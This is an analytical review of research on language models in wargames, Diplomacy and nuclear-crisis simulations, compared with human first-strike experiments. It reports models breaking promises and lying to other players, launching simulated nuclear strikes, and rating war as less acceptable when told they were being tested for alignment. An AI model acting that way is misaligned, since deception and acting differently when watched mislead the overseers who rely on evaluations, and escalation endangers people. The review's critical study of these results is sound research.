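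Duffy and colleagues count all of these as betrayals, but the columns measure quite different behaviour. A model that breaks a promise to join an attack lets down an ally but doesn't use force against it. It may also have tried to join and failed, since the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, and the models found support orders especially hard to write. The first column is the closest to a first strike, and its rates are still high, with Kimi breaking about half of its promises not to attack.

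The lower rates in the first two columns may be partly due to passivity, since a player can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, and some of these models often did nothing. With the basic prompt, Mistral Small ordered its units to stay put 59 per cent of the time. Duffy and colleagues suggest instead that models understand which promises they can keep without giving up much, but passivity is a simpler explanation.

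The researchers easily reduced that passivity with a more aggressive prompt, which told models that holding still meant a "0% WIN RATE" and compared their units to conquistadors. Mistral Small's share of hold orders fell to 24 per cent. With the same prompt, Devstral won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. A model that looks restrained in Diplomacy may therefore just be playing badly, and better advice can make it more aggressive and more successful.

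Alliances also weakened as the game went on. Models broke promises to their immediate neighbours more often than to others. As they gained territory, all the models except Claude Opus 4 usually came to rate every other power as an enemy. Hostility in Qwen3's messages rose over the game, while Kimi's started high and levelled off, and Gemini's and Mistral's stayed low. Kimi bullied weaker opponents but was much more restrained against stronger ones.

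There is some evidence that friendly relations held a strong player back. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with its rivals even when it had a large army, and it did about as well as Kimi. When all communication was removed, o3 did clearly better than Kimi. The researchers suggest that o3 had been reluctant to take land from its friends, but the gap could also have widened because Kimi depended more on talking.

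In a separate test, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Sincere apologies and lies both worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, though lies worked only 11 per cent of the time. The other powers were all copies of Mistral Small, so other models might respond differently.

### Choosing a victim

Games modelled on Civilization, in which players build up societies over a long period, give an agent more choice about whom to fight. *Digital Player* (2025) describes one turn by an agent playing Rome. The agent noticed that the Aztecs were isolated because Egypt and Greece were at war with each other, and that its own army was far stronger than the Aztec army. It declared war on the Aztecs, made a friendly appeal to Egypt and deceived Greece. Greece then sent Rome military and technological help, and the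 Aztecs soon fell.

Rome struck first because it saw an opportunity. It showed no sign of fearing an Aztec attack, so reassuring Rome wouldn't have helped the Aztecs, though an ally might have. A single illustrative turn can't show how often such agents start wars. To find out, a researcher would have to record who declared each war and how strong both sides were at the time.

Agents can learn this kind of opportunism without language. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of simple agents by trial and error in a game called Gathering. The agents earned points for collecting apples, which grew back after a while. Each could also fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. Hitting the other agent earned no points but left more apples for the shooter.

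In Gathering, agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful but learned to fire much more often when apples were scarce. The agents had not been trained on human writing, so competition for apples was enough to make them aggressive. This makes Gathering a clearer case than any of the language-model games, where a model may be repeating what people have written about similar situations.

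### When a model is also the referee

A game with free-form actions needs a way to decide what each action achieves. Rivera and colleagues used fixed rules to determine how each action changed a nation's military strength or economy, but they had GPT-3.5 write the daily summary of what had happened and how relations had changed. Every agent read that summary before its next move, so an alarming summary could have encouraged the escalation that the study was trying to measure.

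The referee can't have affected the first day's scores, because it hadn't written anything yet, but it could have influenced everything afterwards. Rivera and colleagues used the same referee for every model, which makes the comparison between models fairer, and they didn't expect a different referee to change the results much. But GPT-3.5, the model they used as the referee, was also the most escalatory of the four safety-trained players, and they didn't test whether its summaries contributed to that.

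*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much an AI referee can change a game. The exercise was about investigating a cyber incident, so it doesn't measure escalation directly. Players followed a script and stated how likely each of their actions was to succeed. A referee then set the number a 20-sided die had to reach. Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls the same and changed only the referee, so any difference in the outcome came from the referee's rulings.

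How much freedom the referee had affected outcomes more than which model it was. When the model acting as referee could adjust a number from the rulebook, a second run changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes. When it set the number freely, a second run changed 14 to 16 per cent, or about six outcomes in an average game of 42 actions. Replacing Anthropic's Opus 5 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as referee added only about 3 percentage points, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that.

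Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions changed by only 8, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 went the other.

Unlike scripted players, real players react to rulings. If a referee decides that a border raid succeeded, the victim has to respond to that success, and the rest of the crisis may go differently. At a 15 per cent rate of change, ten consecutive rulings would have about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one different outcome. At 5 per cent, the chance would be about 40 per cent. Epstein's figures don't show whether the changes would lead to more war or less. Researchers could test this by starting many copies of a crisis from the same position, giving them different referees, and comparing how far each one escalated.

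The wargaming expert Stephen Downes-Martin, cited by Epstein, calls the referee the "dominant player" because it controls the reality everyone else sees. This also applies to fixed rules. Payne's program awarded territory for nuclear threats, and Ricci's treated mutual destruction as an ordinary defeat. Readers can inspect such rules and work out their effects in advance, which is much harder with a referee that may rule differently the next time. Some seminars at the US Army War College have already used language models to speed up adjudication, according to the college's publication War Room (2026).

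## Do people show more restraint than models?

Most experiments with language models have no human players, so they can't show whether a person in the same position would have held back. The few direct comparisons give mixed results. In a 2024 study, models were more willing than national-security experts to use a new weapon, but also more inclined to wait until fired upon before firing. In Anwar and Georgalos's repeated prisoner's dilemmas, people nearly always defected before GPT-5.2 did. Neither Payne nor Touchent included human players, so anyone who claims that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons has to compare results from different games.

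### Experts and models in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national-security experts with three OpenAI models in the same fictional crisis, in which a US aircraft-carrier group faces a large number of small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The experts formed 48 teams, each playing the US president's advisers. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis.

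The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. In the first move, each team recommended a response and decided when the navy could fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia, whatever the team had recommended. The team then had to plan for a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

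Lamparth and colleagues told each model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) to simulate a team of six people with backgrounds like the experts', write out the team's discussion and report its decisions. The study therefore tests how well models imitate experts, and the models might act differently if they were making the decisions themselves.

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, matched the experts best. It chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as they did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Where the models differed from the experts, they weren't always more aggressive. In the first move, all three were more likely to order the navy to hold fire unless fired upon, which Lamparth and colleagues interpret as avoiding a first strike. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon, but only for automated targeting. In the second move, all three were more likely to step up defence production.

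Payne says the study found models "significantly more aggressive than human participants", which is too strong. Lamparth and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions a team took minus the number of de-escalatory ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive, and closer to the experts, when they wrote out a discussion, so without one they must have been less aggressive than the experts. Only GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as its discussions got longer.

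The experts look more restrained in one respect. Those who de-escalated in the first move were less likely than the models to turn aggressive in the second.

| Chance of aggressive action in the second move | After aggressive action in the first | After de-escalatory action in the first |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The margin of error on the experts' 65 per cent runs from 50 to 78 per cent, so the gap between them and GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. The gaps between the experts and the other two models are more convincing. Even so, most of the experts who began by de-escalating took some aggressive action after the accident.

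The simulated discussions were very different from the human ones. The advisers rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to argue. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not detectably change the team's decisions. In a real team, a determined pacifist might talk the others out of an attack, but that check seems to be missing when a single model writes all six parts. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, although one of them was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives.

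### Comparisons with newer models

Those three models are now old. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and people in 37 per cent. The human figure came from earlier research, so the two groups may not have faced quite the same game.

The review found no comparison of people and models in all-pay auctions, in which losing bidders also pay. Powell models brinkmanship as an auction of this kind, so the review had no comparison for the closest laboratory equivalent of a nuclear crisis.

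Anwar and Georgalos provide a better comparison, because their human players faced GPT-5.2 directly. The model showed more first-mover restraint than its human opponents but was less forgiving. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, both people and models chose more severe actions as a crisis went on.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. Their average rating across 32 versions of the decision was 20.7. When the prompt began with a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start a war. Nobody asked people the same question, so 20.7 could be higher or lower than a human average. Whether models appear more peaceful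 than people could also depend on whether the prompt includes the sentence about testing.

### When people can strike first

People strike first in laboratory games, even when they have nothing to gain from it. Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game* describes a game in which two strangers each have some money and a red button. If neither presses, both keep everything. Whoever presses first pays a small cost, while the other loses a much larger sum and can no longer press. Both players do best if nobody presses, so someone who cares only about money would press only out of fear that the other player will.

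In a 2013 experiment, each player started with 1,500 yen and could press a button that cost 100 yen and took 1,000 from the other player. Almost half of the players pressed it. When only one player in each pair had a working button, just 1 of 26 pressed it. The button cost the same and did the same harm in both versions, so spite explains very little of the original result, and most people who pressed were apparently afraid that the other player would.

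*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) repeated the two-button game with 176 Japanese students and lower stakes. Each student started with 1,000 yen and stood to lose 500, and pressing still cost 100. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent". This time 19.3 per cent of the students pressed. The rate was the same whether the partner belonged to the student's own group or another, though the groups were based only on which of two painters the students preferred.

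The payoffs help explain why fewer people pressed in the second experiment. Suppose the other player presses with probability p, and that if both press, each is equally likely to be first. With the 2013 payoffs, holding back earns 1,500 − 1,000p yen on average and pressing earns 1,400 − 450p, so pressing is better when p is above 18 per cent. With the 2017 payoffs, holding back earns 1,000 − 500p and pressing earns 900 − 200p, so pressing is better only when p is above 33 per cent.

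Almost half of the players pressed in 2013, so those who pressed out of fear were right to. In 2017 only about a fifth pressed, and those who did lost money on average. The button game is therefore a stag hunt, in which holding back is the better choice only if enough other players also hold back. *Preemptive Strikes* reports that people in the same game attacked more often when the researchers raised the risk of being attacked, partly because the players felt less hopeful.

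Fear can have an even larger effect when the game lasts for many rounds. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) introduced a first-strike game in which two players build up earnings and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses everything earned so far and most of what they could earn later, and can't strike back. Abbink and de Haan found no sign of pure nastiness. But Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) write in *Arms Races and Conflict* that fear led up to 80 per cent of players to strike, though trust could also build up between players.

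Abbink, Dong and Huang added weapons to this game. In each of 12 rounds, either player could buy a "rocket" for one Australian dollar. A player with more rockets could strike safely, but if both had the same number, a strike destroyed both sides. Striking cost A$1.50 and earned the attacker nothing.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Both start level and can see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
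| Both start level, but rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

Players mostly struck when they knew it was safe. In the first version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them immediately. When rockets were hidden, one player got ahead in 16 pairs without knowing it, and none of those players struck. Trade helped because two players who agreed on how to divide A$7 in a round usually earned more than the A$1.70 to A$3.40 each would have made alone. A strike ended the trading, so it reduced the attacker's future income.

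In Chupilkin's two-player attack game, 65 per cent of baseline games ended in war. In the rocket game, 45 per cent of human pairs fought in the first version and 70 per cent in the third. But the prompt for the models ranked attacking alone as the best outcome, whereas people had to pay to strike. So although the rates were similar, the people had less to gain from attacking and were probably more fearful. A fair comparison would have models play the button game too, both with a working button for each player and with a working button for only one. Fear couldn't explain a model's attack on a partner that had no working button.

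Touchent's scenarios come closest to the one-button version, because the rival couldn't retaliate. When the model's side was already winning, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in every English run, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7 per cent. Only 4 per cent of people pressed the button when the other player couldn't. However, launching guaranteed the models a victory that their leaders expected of them, while people who pressed the button only lost money.

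People and models sometimes respond to a change in the same way, even when their overall attack rates can't be compared. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play the problem Fearon described, in which a declining power decides whether to fight before its rival grows stronger. People fought less often when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising side could commit to later terms, and when the players could communicate. Chupilkin's models also fought fewer wars when they could send messages.

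### Officials in wargames

Students playing for small sums may not behave like officials considering nuclear war. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of Cold War wargames to study how senior American officials approached that decision. He looked at 26 games held between 1958 and 1972, and found that the players decided against nuclear attacks. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, lists how many of the games contained each type of reason for holding back:

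| Reason | Number of games |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons would be unnecessary or ineffective | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |

In one game, DETEX, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and low-risk as possible, but the players still couldn't see how using them would deter further attacks.

Ludvik admires the evidence but points out that the article says little about the scenarios. It describes one only as "Poland crisis". If that meant Soviet troops putting down unrest, as they had in Hungary in 1956, nobody would have expected the United States to use nuclear weapons, so restraint in that game would mean little. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons debatable.

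Players also know that nobody will die in a wargame. But John McNaughton, a Defense Department aide who had played games developed by Schelling, said during the Cuban missile crisis that it showed "how realistic Schelling's games are". The officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. A model that looks reckless compared with officials could therefore look ordinary compared with students.

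Personal experience may have contributed to this caution. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) describes the people at RAND in the 1950s, many of whom had fled or lived through the Second World War and didn't take nuclear war lightly. Lamparth and colleagues cite Emery's account that when the US military tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but nuclear use also increased. Those programs had little in common with language models, so this is only a loose precedent.

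Human players can also escalate to nuclear war. Proud Prophet, a large American wargame in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to War Room, the game came from a small strategy group that advised the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, writes that the result shocked the participants and helped to turn American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. In a more recent series of 15 games about a war between the United States and China, 3 ended in general nuclear war, which gives some idea of how often people escalate this far.

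Models and people may also agree on when a country is most likely to use nuclear weapons first. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay reports that his model simulations and human tabletop exercises both suggested that the risk is highest when a country is about to lose a regional conventional war, even if its survival isn't at stake. But Keay had given the model military doctrine, historical cases and wargame findings, so some of the agreement may come from the model repeating human conclusions.

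### What the public would accept

American officials in wargames seem to have been more cautious about nuclear weapons than the American public is in surveys. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino described military scenarios to Americans and varied how well nuclear and conventional weapons would work. They found only a weak aversion to nuclear use, and support grew when nuclear weapons were described as more effective. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino found that most Americans would approve of a nuclear attack on Iranian civilians to save the lives of American soldiers.

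Ludvik counts both studies among the growing evidence against a strong public norm. *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by Pauly, points out that the public doesn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Survey respondents also give an opinion on a single choice, with no rival who can respond.

Models' answers also depend heavily on whether force would work. In Chupilkin's questions about starting a war, the probability of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 of the 20 models, and the number of civilian victims had the largest effect for the other three. When the models were told that they were being tested for alignment, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 of them. This was mainly because success and domestic support had less effect than before, and there was no clear evidence that civilian victims had more.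 The questions were about war in general, so they are only roughly comparable to the surveys on nuclear weapons.

Direct questions may not reveal everything a person or a model would approve of. *Hidden Topics* (2026) therefore uses the list experiment, a technique for asking people about embarrassing subjects. Some respondents see a list of harmless statements, and others see the same list with one sensitive statement added. Each reports only how many statements they agree with, so the difference between the two groups' averages estimates support for the sensitive one. Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini both showed some approval of a nuclear first strike, although Gemini approved of it less than of any other controversial policy tested. Without human answers to the same lists, it is unclear whether this approval is unusual.

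### Do models lack a nuclear taboo?

A nuclear taboo is a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong in itself, strong enough to keep leaders from treating them as just another military option. Payne concludes that this taboo was "no impediment" to his models. In 95 per cent of games, at least one model reached the level of tactical nuclear use.

Lacking a nuclear taboo would set models apart from people only if people have one, and the officials in Pauly's wargames seldom mentioned ethics. They talked mainly about retaliation, military usefulness and reputation. If those were their real reasons for restraint, they might also have escalated in games like Payne's, where the program awarded territory for nuclear action, or Touchent's, where the scenarios ruled out retaliation.

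Ludvik takes the near absence of ethical arguments in the records as evidence that most policymakers didn't share the taboo. But people seldom argue against something none of them would propose, so a very strong taboo might also produce few such arguments. Emery's title suggests that people can make moral choices without using moral language.

At least one model launched less often when it used moral language. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning in Touchent's English scenario, it used moral terms in 13 of 30 runs, and it launched in one of those 13 and in 11 of the other 17. The moral terms may not have caused the restraint, since the model wrote its reasoning and its decision together, and Touchent chose the list of terms after reading the model's reasoning.

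*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* found much less nuclear escalation than Payne's games. Eight models answered questions based on 76 crisis scenarios, choosing between no escalation, conventional threats or force, and nuclear threats or force. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, which the researchers call consistent with the nuclear taboo. The models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

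GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in the benchmark, but launched in every English run of Touchent's scenarios. In Payne's games, its behaviour depended largely on whether there was a deadline. Whether GPT-5.2 has the taboo therefore seems to depend on the situation. Even a low chance of nuclear use at each decision can add up over a long crisis, as it may have done in Payne's games.

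One reply to Payne is that people also escalate in games. Proud Prophet shows that they can, but it doesn't show that they escalate as often as his models do. The 3 general nuclear wars in the 15 US–China games can't be compared with his 95 per cent figure either, because that figure also includes limited strikes and some threats.

Another reply is that history contains few comparable crises. No leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Panda and Reddie point out that there have been no nuclear wars between states to study. The strength of this reply depends on how many leaders have faced the kind of pressure that Payne's models did. If there have been only three such crises, each with an even chance of nuclear use, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three ended without it, so that outcome would be weak evidence of a strong taboo.

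A rate as high as 95 per cent is much easier to rule out. If leaders were that likely to use nuclear weapons, they would avoid using them in only 5 per cent of such crises. Even one case, the Cuban missile crisis, would therefore be strong evidence that leaders are more restrained than Payne's models, but only if it was comparable to the crises the models faced. But Kennedy and Khrushchev could negotiate a settlement, which Payne's players had no way to do.

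The benchmark's researchers recommend asking experts to answer the same scenarios as the models. That would provide a human baseline for single decisions, but a baseline for a long crisis would require people to play Payne's game under the same scoring and deadlines as the models.

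## Does the escalation come from the game or from the model?

GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons varied greatly across *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Touchent's game and Payne's simulation, so something about the games must account for most of the difference. But the game can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and four other models always did when Touchent gave nine models the same English prompt, in which their side was already winning.

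Researchers have offered four explanations for why models escalate, and more than one can be true. The game may give models a goal of winning, or its menu of actions may encourage action. The other two explanations concern the model, which may have learned from writing full of threats and nuclear strategy, or had safety training that discourages escalation without ruling it out. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, every model chose more severe actions in the second round of a crisis, as people did, which suggests that the scenario pushed them all in the same direction. The size of the change varied by model.

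### A border dispute with and without a goal

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players ran Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected escalation based on earlier studies. In the first version, the players set their own aims and wrote their moves in free text. They held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without holding demonstrations. In the third version, they explicitly told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

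They suggest that escalation depends on the objectives a game sets, not on the model's disposition. They also say that Payne's set-up differed from theirs in at least two ways, in that he used a menu and specified goals, and that they don't know which difference mattered. Payne writes that his code never spells out what the players ultimately want. However, one side in each game was given the role of aggressor and told to press for advantage. Claude once threatened the rival's cities and gave as its reasons that role and a line in the scenario about an opportunity that "may not come again".

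Putting the two studies side by side shows which combination is missing:

| | Free-text moves | Menu of moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Players set their own aims** | League and Dawson, first two versions: no nuclear war | Neither study |
| **One side must press its advantage** | League and Dawson, third version: nuclear war | Payne: at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games |

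League and Dawson used free text in all three versions, so a menu can't explain why the third ended differently. Nuclear use evidently doesn't require a menu. But their study doesn't show whether a menu would have led to nuclear use without the goal.

League and Dawson describe their work both as three cases with a few runs each and as a three-run study, so they may have played only two games without the goal. Even two games are evidence about Payne's figure. If the true rate of nuclear use in their set-up were 95 per cent, two games would both avoid it only once in 400 attempts, compared with a quarter of the time if the rate were 50 per cent. Their result therefore shows that near-universal nuclear use isn't inevitable, but the goal-free version could still be quite dangerous.

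The wording of the goal also matters. An instruction to resolve a dispute "on its terms" leaves little room for compromise, while an equally explicit instruction to resolve it without a war might have the opposite effect. The third version therefore tests the effect of a goal that discourages settlement, not the effect of having a goal at all.

### A menu without a goal

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* comes closest to filling the empty cell in the table. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, built it with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The benchmark has 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation, and 25 each about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

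In an escalation scenario, the model advises a nuclear-armed country and picks one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The scenario has no score, no rival that replies and no instruction to win.

| Percentage of escalation answers | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 32 | 21.9 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 | 19.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 | 45 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
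| GPT-5.2 | 36 | 15.1 | Under 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 11.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40 | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55 | 7.7 | 0.7 |

Nuclear threats and nuclear use together ranged from 8 per cent of ERNIE's answers to 23 per cent of GLM's. Two of the five options are nuclear, so a model choosing at random would pick one 40 per cent of the time. It would choose no escalation 20 per cent of the time, and every model chose it much more often than that. This suggests that models don't pick forceful actions just because they are among the options.

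The models can't be ranked on a single scale from peaceful to aggressive. Gemini chose both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

The researchers also checked whether the answer options left out responses that models would otherwise have given. They repeated a small sample of questions with the option "None of the above" and asked any model that chose it to describe what it would do instead. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and in 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects. Two of the researchers then matched each of the 40 proposals to the original options. For 28 proposals, at least one of them picked the option that the same model had usually chosen before. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation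 and four towards more force.

A fixed menu may therefore make models look slightly more forceful, but the effect is much too small to explain the gap between this benchmark and Payne's games. Payne's menu included concessions, which no model used.

A menu could still contribute to escalation by leaving out bargains. In the arms-control questions, all 14 answers that rejected the listed options proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Payne's players had no way to agree to exchange concessions. A free-text game could allow this, which may partly explain why League and Dawson's players found ways out of the crisis.

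### Pressure in a sentence

The benchmark's researchers also tested whether alarming language alone would make models more forceful. In one version of each escalation scenario, they added a sentence saying that the situation threatened the country's survival and another saying that some people were advocating a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the share of nuclear threats and use for three of the eight models by more than chance would explain:

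| | Without the sentences | With the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.8% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.8% | 17.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.9% | 25.0% |

Gemini's rate stayed at 13.2 per cent. A version that instead mentioned a tactical strike had a clear effect only on DeepSeek. The two sentences always appeared together, so the results don't show whether a model responded to the danger or to the suggestion of a strike.

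For GPT-5.2, the sentences raised the rate by about a third, a modest increase compared with its change under deadlines in Payne's games. This may be because a sentence can describe a threat to survival without changing what happens if the model holds back. In Payne's games, a restrained player lost territory under the scoring rules, and the deadline made the loss final.

The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five repeats for only 43 per cent of escalation questions, with a range from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. Even a model with a strong tendency towards one answer would vary this much, since one that gives its most common answer 85 per cent of the time will give it five times in a row only 44 per cent of the time. But for 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some repeats and a non-nuclear one in others. Those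 questions accounted for 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers.

A model's tendency to escalate is therefore better described as a probability than as a fixed policy, so comparing two versions of a game can easily mislead if each was played only a few times.

### What the models have read

Panda and Reddie, two specialists in nuclear policy and wargaming, attribute escalation to the text that models are trained on. The best-known works on nuclear strategy, by writers such as Schelling, Kahn and Jervis, are about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires rivals to believe they would. The private discussions in which officials express doubts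 rarely reach the training data.

Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation but didn't test it. The public record also contains a great deal of writing about Hiroshima, disarmament and the horror of nuclear war, so the explanation works only if something in the prompt makes the model draw on the strategists' writing instead. A prompt that casts the model as a strategic adviser might do that.

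There is good evidence that a model's training data affects its answers in crisis scenarios. The benchmark put different countries into the same scenarios, so any difference in the answers had to come mostly from what the models had already learned about those countries.

| Country the model advised | Nuclear threats or use, average of eight models |
|---|---|
| United States | 9.6% |
| India | 11.2% |
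| Israel | 11.2% |
| China | 12.3% |
| United Kingdom | 13.8% |
| France | 16.8% |
| Russia | 16.9% |
| Pakistan | 19.9% |
| North Korea | 31.1% |

GLM chose a nuclear option in 55 per cent of its answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for Israel. Claude varied less, from 7 per cent for Israel to 16 per cent for Pakistan. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that the choice of country mattered more than the added sentences about pressure. It also cautions that the benchmark can't show why models differ, or whether they are biased or responding to legitimate differences between scenarios. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

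Training text can also encourage restraint. In the sample the researchers reviewed by hand, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. This supports a broader version of Panda and Reddie's explanation, in which models reproduce whatever their training text associates with a role, whether threats or promises.

In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened in the game. If a nuclear crisis closely resembles a familiar story, a model might follow that story too. Payne's two countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union, but the Cold War ended without nuclear use, so simply repeating history wouldn't explain his results.

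### A rival that can't strike back

Touchent found that the language a model reasons in can change its decision. The model advises Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Each round, both sides choose a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Touchent fixed the first nine rounds in advance, and the prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

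Touchent wrote the prompt in English and had Claude Opus 4.6 translate it into three other languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each version 30 times.

| Percentage of Sonnet's runs with a launch | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Japanese | 90 | 17 | 0 |
| French | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Portuguese | 100 | 97 | 17 |

A poor translation could have caused some of these differences. To check, Touchent used the winning scenario and told Sonnet which language to write its analysis in, pairing an English prompt with Japanese analysis and vice versa.

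| Percentage of runs with a launch | Analysis in English | Analysis in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93 | 37 |
| Japanese prompt | 80 | 7 |

Switching the analysis to Japanese reduced launches by 56 percentage points with the English prompt and by 73 with the Japanese one. Switching only the prompt had a much smaller effect. The scenario, goal and model are the same across the top row, so none of them can explain the drop from 93 to 37 per cent, and neither can translation. As noted earlier, though, the instruction to write the analysis in English itself made launches more common.

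Touchent suggests that Japanese brings up different associations. The language has a prefix, *hibaku*, for people and things exposed to the atomic bombs, including pianos and streetcars. But across 8,646 written explanations, the models mentioned Hiroshima in Japanese only once. French, which has no such prefix, also reduced Sonnet's launches to zero in the winning scenario. Other models' results fit this explanation even less well. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was winning, it launched in 53 per cent of English runs and 13 per cent of Japanese ones, but in every French and Portuguese run. From a level position, Opus never launched in English but launched in 30 per cent of Portuguese runs.

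Language had little effect on five models, which launched in most runs whatever the scenario. GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every combination of scenario and language. The lowest rate in any combination was 87 per cent for Qwen3-Max, 83 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 and 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

These models have presumably read plenty of Japanese too. So training text may help explain why a hesitant model decides as it does, but it doesn't explain why some models hesitate and others don't.

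### Did they have to launch to win?

Touchent describes a launch as always the best move because it guarantees victory without risk, but in two of the three scenarios it wasn't the only move that did. A side gains 5 per cent of the resource for each level by which it exceeds its rival, and nothing if it only matches it. Beta can't go above level 8. When Alpha leads by 55 per cent to 10, it can guarantee victory by choosing level 8, because Beta can at most match it and so can't gain anything.

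Alpha also had a safe way to win from a tied position. Level 9, which arms the nuclear weapons, is higher than any level Beta can choose. Alpha used it in round nine and gained 5 per cent, and the prompt doesn't forbid using it again. Using it in round ten would have broken the 30–30 tie without a launch, which only the losing scenario required.

The goal of winning therefore can't by itself explain why GPT-5.2 launched from a winning position. GPT-5.2 misread the rules when it wrote that any other move risked "leaving residual uncertainty". In one run, Sonnet acknowledged that a win by 45 points and a win by 100 both counted as wins, but it still launched because it took its mission to be "to maximize control". The prompt had asked only for more control than Beta.

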